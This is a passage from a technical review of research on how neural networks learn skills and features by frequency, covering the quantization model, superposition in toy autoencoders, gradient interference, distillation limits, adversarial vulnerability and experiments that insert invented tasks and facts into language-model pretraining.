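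With squared error, the expected loss is half the sum of pₖ(S − Rₖ)² over all skills. The gradient for aₖ is proportional to bₖ, and the gradient for bₖ is proportional to aₖ. While both are tiny, neither changes much, but growth in one speeds up the other, until Rₖ gets close to S and there is little error left to correct. If the two start out equal,

dRₖ/dt = 2ηpₖRₖ(S − Rₖ)

where η is the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

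Rₖ(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/Rₖ(0) − 1) e^(−2ηpₖSt))

Frequency and time appear only as the product pₖt. If all skills start at the same strength, they follow the same curve, stretched in time by a factor of 1/pₖ. With α = 0.6, the second skill takes three times as long as the first, and the fifth takes thirteen times as long. The mathematics is the same as for deep linear networks, with frequency in place of a component's strength.

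In the model, learning happens in distinct stages, with each skill complete before the next begins, only if the skills' starting strengths are small. Suppose a skill begins to emerge at 5 percent of its final strength and is complete at 95 percent, and let α be 0.6. For the first skill to finish before the second emerges, the starting strength must be below about 1/350 of the final strength. For the fourth to finish before the fifth emerges, it must be below about one part in 17 million. Among rarer skills, neighbours have similar frequencies, so their learning almost inevitably overlaps.

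A real network isn't given the functions gₖ and has to learn which bits matter. To account for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill and used the results to set one constant for each resource. Learning was about 22 times slower than in the basic model, and the network needed about 800 examples and about four hidden units to learn the skill. They then predicted, without further fitting, when a network trained on five skills with α = 0.6 would learn each one. In that mixture, the most common skill makes up 59 percent of inputs and the rarest 4.5 percent, so a training set must have about 1,350 examples to include 800 of the most common skill and about 17,700 to include 800 of the rarest.

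The predictions were close for all three resources, even though the constants were measured on only one skill. The real network took longer to finish learning each skill than the model predicted, because several hidden units contribute to a skill and some grow more slowly than others. The network also improved more abruptly than the model as the amount of data increased. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones.

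Only the trained networks provide evidence that networks of limited size learn the most frequent skills, because the solvable model contains those skills by definition. On average, the trained networks used their hidden units for common skills first. But the results varied considerably between runs, and occasionally a network learned a rarer skill in place of a more common one, even though both reduced the loss by the same amount per use. Nam and colleagues suspect that favourable starting values caused these exceptions.

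They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on five skills with α = 0.9. Over five runs, the time for the k-th skill to reach 5 percent of full strength was proportional to k^1.9, and therefore to 1/p. It isn't clear why Michaud and colleagues found a weaker dependence. They timed the end of learning rather than the beginning, used a different loss and had far more subtasks, and any of these differences might matter.

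The solvable model supports the explanation that having too few subtasks makes the loss fall faster than the predicted power law. In a simulation with α = 0.1, the loss fell faster than predicted even with 50,000 skills, and correcting for the finite number of skills removed most of the discrepancy.

### A mixture of regression tasks

A parity is either solved or unsolved, and solving any of them reduces the loss by the same amount per example, so experiments on parities can't separate the effect of utility from that of frequency. Huang and colleagues designed tasks that a network can learn in part, and whose parts differ in value. In their experiments, each input is a random point in a 1,024-dimensional space. Each task has its own set of directions, perpendicular to those of every other task, and the correct output is the input's coordinates along those directions, each multiplied by a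 fixed scale.

The network has a shared encoder that compresses the input into N numbers, where N is the width. Each task has its own decoder that turns these numbers into an answer, and the network always uses the correct decoder. The tasks therefore compete only for capacity in the encoder.

If the encoder discards the j-th direction of task k, the squared error on that task rises by an amount λₖⱼ. The list of these amounts is the task's spectrum. Task k occurs with frequency πₖ, so discarding the direction adds

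uₖⱼ = πₖλₖⱼ

to the expected loss. This is the direction's utility, and the lowest possible expected loss comes from keeping the N directions with the highest utilities. An encoder could also store blends of several directions, but Huang and colleagues prove that no blend does better.

For example, suppose a common task makes up 99 percent of the data and a rare one 1 percent, and both have the spectrum λⱼ = 1/j² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). The rare task's first direction has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth direction has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.0122, and its tenth has 0.99/100, or 0.0099. The best encoder therefore includes the rare task's first direction only at width 10, after nine directions of the common task. If both spectra continue indefinitely, the best encoders are as follows.

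| Width | Common directions kept | Rare directions kept | Common task's error remaining | Rare task's error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 21 | 19 | 2 | 3% | 24% |
| 98 | 89 | 9 | 0.7% | 6% |

A network trained only on the rare task would need a width of 9 to remove 94 percent of the task's error. A network trained on the mixture needs a width of 98 to do as well on it. The narrower network can represent the rare task, but using its capacity that way would raise the expected loss. The example also shows that a network can learn the rare task's first direction long before it has learned everything about the common task, because the common task's later directions reduce the loss so little.

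Huang and colleagues tested the theorem on 32 tasks with power-law frequencies and the same 1/j² spectrum for every task. After 100,000 steps, the loss on each task closely matched the prediction across a range of widths and frequency distributions. In a simpler version, each task had a single direction of equal value, so utility was proportional to frequency. An encoder of width N then kept almost exactly the N most common tasks.

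They also extended training to a million steps for six widths between 8 and 256. Tasks that a network had not learned after 100,000 steps still showed no improvement. This rules out slow learning much more convincingly than the parity experiment does, so it is better evidence for an order across model sizes.

In another set of runs, the rarest task had the slowest-falling spectrum and the most common task had the fastest-falling one. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. The rarest task's third direction was valuable enough that networks learned it before some later directions of more common tasks. Utility still predicted the losses well.

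### Gradient interference

The theorem shows which directions are best to keep, but not how training finds them. A rare task contributes little to each training step, and updates from common tasks may undo what the network has learned from the rare one. This is called gradient interference, and Huang and colleagues argue that it affects wide networks less.

Part of the argument is that a common task stops changing the encoder once the encoder represents everything useful for that task. Let δ be the total utility of the common tasks' directions that the encoder doesn't yet represent, and let μ₁ be the highest utility among all their directions. The combined gradient from the common tasks is at most 2√(μ₁δ). A wide network can represent nearly everything useful for the common tasks, so δ is small and little gradient is left to disturb anything else. Reducing δ to a hundredth of its value reduces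 the limit to a tenth.

This limit does not by itself explain why narrow networks forget. A narrow encoder that has settled on the best directions for the common tasks also gets no gradient from them on average, even though δ is large. The difference appears when a batch of rare examples tilts one of its directions towards the rare task. Let μ_N be the utility of the least valuable common direction in the encoder, and suppose that this direction tilts by an angle θ towards a rare direction of utility π_rλ_r. The expected loss changes by

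(μ_N − π_rλ_r) sin²θ

If μ_N is larger than the rare direction's utility, π_rλ_r, the tilt raises the loss and training reverses it. If μ_N is smaller, the tilt lowers the loss and training continues it until the rare direction has replaced the common one. The critical width for a rare direction is therefore the smallest N at which μ_N is no higher than π_rλ_r. In the example with 99 percent and 1 percent tasks, μ_N is 0.11 at width 3, eleven times the rare direction's utility, so the network does not learn the rare task. At width 9, μ_N is still slightly too high, and the network first learns the rare task at the critical width of 10.

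The speed of forgetting is easiest to see in an encoder with a single unit and two tasks of one direction each. If the unit points almost exactly along the common direction, each step on the common task multiplies its small tilt towards the rare direction by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After G such steps, the tilt is about e^(−2ηG) times its original size. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14 percent of it remains after 100 steps and practically nothing after 1,000. Learning the rare task then has to start again at the next rare example, and it starts slowly because the gradient from the rare task is proportional to the tilt when the tilt is small.

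To observe this cycle, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest of their 32 tasks for a gap of G steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. The task made up about 0.06 percent of the data and a batch held 512 examples, so each special batch contained about 20 rare examples with a gap of 64 steps and about 400 with a gap of 1,280 steps.

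Narrow networks learned something about the rare task from each special batch but lost nearly all of it before the next one. Wide networks kept enough between special batches to build on, and their representation of the task improved during training. Longer gaps between special batches led to worse final results at every width, but the decline was much steeper for narrow networks. Networks of intermediate width learned the rare task only if the gaps were short. Performance on the common tasks hardly changed.

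Some of the effect of long gaps could come from limits on how far a single batch can move the network. Huang and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the gradients, and they also capped the size of the gradient at each step. Four hundred rare examples in one batch may therefore teach the network less than the same number spread over twenty batches, even if it forgets nothing in between. The evidence for forgetting doesn't depend on comparing gaps, because single runs show a decline after each special batch.

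The experiment shows that the learn-and-forget cycle can happen, and that overall frequency doesn't fully determine whether a network learns a task. The intermediate networks had the same capacity and were trained on the rare task equally often, but whether they learned it depended on how its examples were spaced. In ordinary shuffled training data, frequency determines the average spacing. If batches hold 1,000 examples, a skill needed on one input in a million comes up about once every 1,000 steps, and a skill ten times rarer comes up about once every 10,000. Rarity then slows learning both because there are fewer examples and because the network has more time to forget each one.

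How much this matters outside the toy setting depends on how strongly real tasks compete. The regression tasks share no directions, so learning a common task never helps with a rare one, and any direction the encoder uses for one task is unavailable to the others. In a language model, common tasks may leave behind features that rare ones can reuse, which would make forgetting less severe. Huang and colleagues also looked for the cycle in language models by inserting artificial tasks into the models' pretraining text.

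## Toy autoencoders: which features are dropped and which overlap

In the regression tasks of Huang and colleagues, width limited how many directions the encoder could keep, and the best encoder kept only the most useful ones. When each feature is absent from most inputs, however, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A small network may therefore represent a rare feature without dropping a common one.

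### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow hidden layer. The input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them usually zero. The hidden layer has m dimensions, fewer than n, and the output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

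The matrix W turns the n strengths into m numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ turns those back into n numbers. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The column's length is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. The overlap between two directions, Wᵢ·Wⱼ, determines how much of feature j leaks into the output for feature i. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

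In the demonstration, the autoencoder had two dimensions for five features of different importance. Importance is a weight on each feature's squared error, so it acts like the saving per use. When every feature was active on every input, the two most important features each had their own dimension and the other three had no direction. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the four most important formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth still had no direction. At 90 percent, all five had directions, arranged as a pentagon.

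A feature can therefore have its own dimension, a direction that overlaps with others, or no direction. All five features were equally frequent within each run, so the demonstration shows the effect of overall sparsity but not whether common features are represented better than rare ones.

Superposition depends on the ReLU. Without it, two overlapping features cause an error whenever either is active, and Elhage and colleagues' analysis implies that representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so two features pointing in opposite directions cause no error as long as only one is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares ReLU and linear readouts for two on/off features that share one dimension. If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, a ReLU readout accounts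 for about 99 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout accounts for only half, however rare the features are. A linear test can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network represents.

### The price of a shared dimension

Rarity affects this trade-off in two ways. It lowers a feature's utility, but it also means the feature is seldom active at the same time as the one that shares its dimension. Storing a rare feature therefore causes little representational interference, which is the error that occurs when both features are active at once.

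*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives formulas for both effects. Suppose one feature has its own dimension and the network adds a second feature pointing the opposite way. Each is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the other. When active, its strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the average strength is 1 and the average squared strength is 4/3.

If the second feature had no direction, the network's best output for it would always be the feature's mean, 0.01. The average squared error would then be 0.01 × 4/3 − 0.01², or about 0.013, and giving the feature a direction reduces the error by this amount.

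The overlap increases the loss on inputs where both features are active. If their strengths are v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the larger, the hidden layer holds only the difference. The outputs are v₁ − v₂ and 0, so each is wrong by v₂. The smaller of two such strengths has an average square of 2/3, so each collision adds an average of 4/3 to the loss. Collisions occur on one input in 10,000, so they add about 0.00013 to the loss over all inputs, which is about a hundredth of the gain.

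Now suppose the partner has frequency p and the new feature has frequency q. The gain from sharing is about 4q/3 and the added loss is 4pq/3, so their ratio is about 1/p. Because q cancels, whether the gain exceeds the added loss depends on the partner's frequency.

| Partner active | New feature active | Gain | Added loss | Share of new feature's uses that collide | Share of partner's uses that collide |
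|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.0013 | 0.00013 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0013 | 0.00067 | 50% | 0.1% |

In the third row, the rare feature collides a hundred times as often per use as the common feature it overlaps with. In a collision, each feature has half the squared error it would have with no direction. So overall, the rare feature has about 5 percent of the error it would have if the network dropped it, and the common feature has 0.05 percent.

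When several pairs of features must overlap, total interference is lowest if the most common features are paired with the rarest. If four features are active on 10, 1, 1 and 0.1 percent of inputs, pairing the 10 percent feature with the 0.1 percent one instead of a 1 percent one makes collisions, where both features in a pair are active at once, about five times less frequent. The pairing with the lowest average loss therefore puts the rarest feature with the most common one, which is the most likely to interfere with it.

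All this assumes that features occur independently, but how they co-occur can matter as much as how common they are. If the new feature appeared only alongside its partner, the two would collide every time and adding it would gain nothing. Sharing would cause no collisions if the two never appeared together. Elhage and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained networks, where features that occur together tended to be at right angles and features that exclude each other pointed in opposite directions. When there was too little room for two correlated features, they merged into a single direction.

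### Why networks still drop rare features

The arithmetic for pairs implies that no feature is too rare to be worth adding, but m dimensions fit only m opposite pairs. With more than 2m features, some directions must overlap in ways that cause interference the ReLU cannot fully remove.

In a regular pentagon, for example, each direction is 72 degrees from its two nearest neighbours and overlaps each by about 0.31. A feature that is active alone therefore leaks into two other outputs. A negative bias can remove small leaks, but it also weakens genuine signals. Including the fifth feature thus increases the error whenever any of the other four is active, however rare the fifth is, while the benefit of including it is proportional to its frequency. Below some frequency, the loss is lower if the model drops the fifth feature and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs.

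Elhage and colleagues observed this switch by changing the frequency of one of five equally important features, while the other four were active on 5 percent of inputs. The other features' directions moved away from the fifth when it was more common than they were, and closer when it was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, or active on roughly 2 percent of inputs, the best arrangement changed abruptly from a pentagon to two pairs, with no direction for the rare feature. Only its frequency had changed, so this is good evidence that frequency alone can determine whether a network represents a feature.

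The result describes the best arrangement, which training doesn't always reach. Gradient descent did not easily move between a pentagon and two pairs, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and used the run with the lowest loss. A single run might keep different features from the best network.

How many features a network drops may also depend partly on how the loss treats large errors. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When it minimised a higher power of the error, from 2.5 up to 8, the errors spread almost evenly over all 100. Higher powers penalise a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, which discourages dropping a feature entirely. However,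 this task required computation as well as storage, and the autoencoders above share dimensions even under squared error.

### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on an average input. Narrow networks still represented only some of the features, whose directions had substantial length, while the rest had directions of almost zero length. As width increased, the represented group grew continuously until it included every feature. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so directions overlapped both when some features were dropped and when all were represented.

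Since these features were interchangeable, a missing feature doesn't by itself imply that the network learns features in order of frequency. A network without room for every feature has to drop some, and if all are equally useful, which ones it drops is arbitrary.

The transition follows from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it adds interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with width. If n is the total number of features and Ē the mean number active at once, full representation becomes worthwhile at a width of order

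Ē log(n/Ē)

For strengths between 0 and 2, the leading term of Guo and colleagues' theory gives exactly this expression, with a natural logarithm. Fifty active features out of 10,000 would then need about 265 dimensions, or one for every 38 features. This estimate is rough because the derivation assumes that log(n/Ē) is large. The estimated width is also twice the width at which a represented feature and a dropped one would have equal errors, because each added direction increases the noise for all the others.

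Below the transition, most of the loss comes from missing features and falls slowly as width increases. Above it, the loss comes from interference and is roughly proportional to 1/width.

Guo and colleagues then gave the features power-law frequencies. In networks too narrow for all of them, common features were more likely to have a direction. The theory, adapted to this case, predicts that features are added from most common to rarest as width increases. The directions of common features also overlapped less with others, so these features picked up less noise and needed less filtering by the bias. Unequal frequencies lowered the loss but increased the width needed to represent every feature, because the rarest features are added last.

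This supports the view that wider toy models add features in order of frequency, until every feature has a direction. Beyond that, extra width only helps the model represent those features more accurately. However, the evidence covers moderate differences in feature frequency. In one case from Guo and colleagues, the frequency of the k-th feature is proportional to k^(−0.2), so the most common of the 10,000 features is about six times as common as the rarest. With an exponent of −1, it would be 10,000 times as common.

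### Weak and strong superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varied the amount of superposition without changing the data by adjusting weight decay, which shrinks parameters at every training step. With ordinary weight decay, only the most common features kept directions of substantial length. With reversed weight decay, which pushed every direction towards a length of 1, nearly all features kept directions of substantial length.

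In ideal weak superposition, the m most common features have directions that don't overlap, and the other features have no direction. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of these missing features, which is the same sum as in the quantization model. If the k-th feature has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss falls as m^(−α). Losses in the networks closely matched this account, and they followed a power law in width only when the feature frequencies also followed a power law.

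In strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from overlap between directions. If many more directions than dimensions are spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, where m is the width. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m whether frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. The exponent of 1/m changed only when the power law was steep. In the notation used here, it was approximately the larger of 1 and 2α. They observed this rule in experiments and could explain its two extremes, but could not derive where it switches between them.

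Under strong superposition, frequency still affected how much individual features overlapped. Roughly m²/2 directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, and the most common features were the most likely to have these directions. Rarer features overlapped more, but there was no frequency below which features were dropped.

Under strong superposition, a wider network lowers its loss by reducing the error on features it already represents, rather than by adding rarer ones. A smooth power-law loss is therefore weaker evidence for the ordered list of skills in the quantization model. A looser frequency order could still hold, since common features should reach any given accuracy at a smaller width than rare ones. But no frequency rank would separate learned features from unlearned ones, and α usually couldn't be inferred from the loss exponent.

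Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in the strong regime. They treated each token as a feature and examined the network's last matrix, which converts the hidden layer into a score for every token. In four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, squared overlaps in this matrix fell roughly as 1/width. After subtracting a constant for each family and test set, they found the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near −1, which makes α close to 0, so weak superposition would predict almost no improvement with width.

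The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the final matrix, so they don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Wider language models are also usually deeper, and greater depth lowers the loss. The exponent is hard to compare with earlier ones. If parameters grow with width as they do in the Chinchilla models, an exponent of 0.91 for width corresponds to about 0.36 for parameter count, several times the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia. Part of the difference may come from how each fit estimates the loss that no model can remove.

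Tokens are also not skills, because many skills require the network to compute something new, whereas the toy autoencoder only stores features and returns them. Shi and colleagues review work by Adler and Shavit on how many dimensions each task needs. If only a few features are active at once, storing d of them takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d. But to be able to compute any chosen list of d pairwise conjunctions, such as "French and about sport", a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(d log d). For a million items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 dimensions for storage and 3,700 for computation. A network might therefore represent every feature and still lack the capacity to compute with the rare ones. In that case, the quantization model could be right about skills even if it is wrong about features.

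Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument to scaling laws in general. They propose that a model's excess loss is the sum of three terms, proportional to 1/width, 1/depth and training time to the power −1/3. Feature frequencies would then change the size of each term but not its exponent. They contrast this with what they call the mainstream view, in which models learn frequent skills first and the data determine the exponents. Their formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, though Pythia spans a limited range of sizes. If they are right, researchers can't infer the frequency distribution of skills from the exponents. Like other formulas for the total loss, theirs doesn't determine the order in which models learn skills.

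### Narrow copies of a language model

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea of a cutoff to a real language model. In distillation, a small student network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Sarkar and Deka propose that a narrow student has room for only a limited number of the teacher's features, and that dropping the rest sets a minimum loss that further training can't reduce.

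The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into candidate features, found 28,665 features in one middle layer, with about 218 active at a time. The formula for the width needed to hold all the features is equivalent to Ē ln(n/Ē), where n is the number of features and Ē is the average number active at a time, and it gives 1,065. A student of width 128 would have room for 3,446 features and would lose the other 25,219.

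Sarkar and Deka trained five students of different widths, all with the teacher's 24 layers. The remaining mismatch with the teacher fell from 1.32 nats per token at width 128 to 0.586 at width 1,024, which is the teacher's own width. Sarkar and Deka therefore treat 0.586 as unrelated to width. On that basis, width accounts for about 56 percent of the narrowest student's mismatch.

The formula fits the pattern well, but the test is easy to pass. The fit has two adjustable constants and only five data points, and almost any theory would predict that wider students do better. In toy autoencoders, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.93, but the mean absolute percentage error was 93.9 percent. The capacity estimate is also slightly inconsistent with the measurements behind it, since it implies that the teacher has no room for 1,097 of the features that the sparse autoencoder found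 in it. The sparse autoencoder could not have found more than 32,768 features, because it has only that many units. Another 10,000 training steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8 percent, so that student had not quite reached a minimum.

The study provides little direct evidence on which features a narrow network loses. Sarkar and Deka ranked features by average squared activation, which combines frequency with strength, and assumed that students keep those at the top. They did not check individual features, but they did test whether a linear classifier could detect six broad properties of a text, such as being in French or about sport, from the hidden layer. At width 128, accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the teacher's on any of the six. This result is consistent with students losing fine detail first. But hundreds of features may carry information about each broad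 property, so a classifier could still detect it after the student had lost many of them in almost any order.

### Adversarial weakness

Overlap adds little error on average because overlapping features are rarely active together in the training data. An attacker can activate them together on purpose. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a large error.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. If three of them are active at strength 1, they add 0.15 to the target's output, which a bias of −0.15 cancels. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5, which is more than the bias can cancel. This change has the same vector length as turning on a single feature at strength 1. Such a combination may never occur in training, so preventing this error would barely reduce the expected loss.

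In the toy autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attacks one tenth the size of an average input more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack on networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them per dimension and became easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

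Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which made them more robust. These networks represented fewer features per dimension than normally trained networks at the same sparsity. This training gives weight to harmful combinations that would otherwise almost never occur, so the extra features hurt the network more than they help it.

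The evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust image classifiers more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But Bereska and colleagues, as cited by Shi and colleagues, found that a different measure, the effective number of features, sometimes rose as networks became more robust. Whether it rose or fell seemed to depend on how hard the task was relative to the network's capacity.

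## Tasks inserted into language-model pretraining at a set frequency

A skill's frequency in ordinary text is hard to measure because the same skill can be worded in many ways. Common skills may also be easier than rare ones. Researchers can avoid both problems by inserting an invented task or fact that appears nowhere else in the training text and changing only how often it appears. This makes insertion the strongest test of whether real language models learn frequent skills first.

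### Two invented tasks in OLMo

Huang and colleagues inserted two tasks into the pretraining of OLMo, an open family of language models. Both tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each standing for a number from 0 to 99. An instance consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two other tokens, which indicate whether the first number is smaller than the second. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means true. In modular addition, the answer is the token for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

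Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half appeared in training, and the other half were held out to test whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised answers. The models had 4 million to 4 billion parameters and trained on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a large open collection of text. Task frequencies ranged from 7.8 in a thousand to 2.4 in a hundred million. At a frequency of 2.4 in ten million, each batch of about 4.2 million tokens contains one instance of the task, and each training pair appears about ten times over a full run of 50,000 batches. At the lowest frequency, each training pair appears about once.

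Models learned the comparison task sooner when it was more frequent. Since nothing else differed between these runs, this is strong evidence that frequency affects when a task is learned. Larger models also learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. They did better on the held-out pairs as well as the training pairs, so they had done more than memorise answers. On modular addition, only the larger models generalised, and only at the higher frequencies. They showed *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right.

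To see whether the small models were just slower or had hit a limit, Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary text. At frequencies between 2.4 in a million and 2.4 in a hundred thousand, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so larger models differed only in moving along it faster. At 2.4 in ten million, the smaller models left the curve one by one, as their loss on ordinary text kept falling but their loss on the task levelled off. This looks like an order across model sizes, but the runs were too short to show whether the smaller models had hit a limit. A small model that has seen each pair ten times might still learn the task with a hundred times as much data.

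The two tasks also differ in how much a model gains by learning them. A model that knows the format but not the rule must guess between two answers in the comparison task, for a loss of about 0.69 nats, and among 100 in modular addition, for a loss of about 4.6 nats. Learning addition therefore reduces the loss more than six times as much per example, yet addition seems to have been much harder to learn. When Huang and colleagues compared the internal features of models of different sizes, they used a frequency of 2.4 in a million for comparison and 7.8 in a thousand for addition, which is over 3,000 times higher. So even if models learn a given task sooner when it appears more often, they may not learn a more frequent task before a different, rarer one.

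### Spacing, features and gradients

In a language-model version of their spacing experiment, Huang and colleagues inserted N instances of the comparison task every N batches, with N between 1 and 100, so the overall frequency was the same in every run. Short gaps barely changed the final loss on the task, but long gaps raised it. With a gap of 100 batches, larger models kept more of what they had learned from each insertion. As in the regression experiment, packing many examples into one batch may explain part of the higher loss.

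They then looked for the features the models used. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded each token's place in the order. To check that the model relied on this direction, they replaced the value along it with the value from another token. In 96 percent of cases, the model then gave the correct answer for the substituted token. For modular addition, the features were Fourier modes, which are waves over the 100 possible sums. Other researchers had already found these in small networks that do modular addition. Both kinds of feature appeared sooner in larger models and in models that saw the task more often, and their presence correlated with high accuracy on held-out pairs. The effect of frequency therefore extends to internal features, at least for these two tasks.

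The evidence on gradient interference is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the comparison task and calculated the gradient that would most improve performance on it. They compared this with the gradients from training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300M model. In the 20M model, it varied widely from batch to batch. The gradient from ordinary text alone had a similarity to the task gradient of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1B model.

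Huang and colleagues interpret the 20M result as random collisions between ordinary text and the task. Random collisions would make learning noisier, but a positive similarity means that, on average, ordinary text pushed these neurons in a direction that helped the task. It would have to push the other way to undo learning. Some of the difference between models is also expected, because random directions overlap less in more dimensions. The measurements suggest that a rare task gets a cleaner signal in a large model, but they don't directly show that ordinary text erases the task from a small one.

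### A critical frequency for facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) inserted facts instead of tasks in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented up to 2.56 million people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They wrote these facts into short biographies with varied sentences and mixed them into web text. They counted a fact as learned if the model correctly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

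With a fixed share of biographies in the mixture, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a critical model size, recall rose quickly to more than 60 percent. The share also had a critical value. The table shows results for a model with 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens. The number of appearances follows from the size of the biography collection.

| Share of biographies in the data | Appearances of each biography | Facts recalled |
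|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | about 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | about 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | about 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | about 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | about 450 | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4 percent. These shares are large, but each biography is rare, appearing about once in 160 million tokens at a share of 20 percent.

To test whether the model with a 20 percent share just needed more training, Gu and colleagues extended its run to 512 billion tokens, in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Its recall stayed near zero, whereas a model with a 45 percent share had learned most of the facts after 450 appearances. This conflicts with the quantization model's assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, which implies that a fact needs the same number of appearances at any frequency. The assumption held roughly for shares above 40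 percent, but below that the required training time grew at least exponentially as the share fell.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by how an ideal model would divide its capacity. One bit of capacity used for a fact with frequency f lowers the expected loss by f bits. One bit used for web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, this amount is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). A fact is worth storing only if f is higher than this amount. Since the biographies are equally frequent, they all become worth storing at about the same point, which explains the sudden rise. The quantization model gives the same exponent for the frequency of the rarest skill that a network has room for.

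To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with power-law frequencies. The lowest frequency at which models recalled about 80 percent of the facts scaled with model size to the power −1.15. The exponent predicted from the loss on web text was −1.28. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with a prediction of 19. The measured exponent is close to the predicted one, and it comes from which facts each model learned rather than from a fit to total loss. But the theory assumes that training finds the best allocation. Gradient interference could also produce a threshold, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

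The clearest evidence that frequency matters comes from an experiment in which Gu and colleagues increased recall by removing facts from the training data. A model with 410 million parameters recalled 0.4 percent of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 20 percent of its data. When the researchers kept only half of the biographies and repeated them twice as often, so that they still made up 20 percent of the data, the model recalled 37.5 percent of the original 1.28 million. When they kept 62.5 percent, each biography was again too rare, and recall fell to 1.2 percent.

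Thresholds also appeared for procedures, such as finding the largest of 30 numbers. On that task, a 70M model reached 60 percent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of 10^60 possible inputs, so it can't have memorised the answers. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes in real collections such as Wikipedia, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty. They ran most of their experiments only once because of the cost, though the pattern in the table held across three random seeds.

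### Other insertion studies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times, choosing the number of copies of each text at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised texts with more copies better, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. For the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker with 500 billion tokens, where the copies made up a smaller fraction of the text. This agrees with Gu and colleagues that relative frequency matters as well as the raw count.

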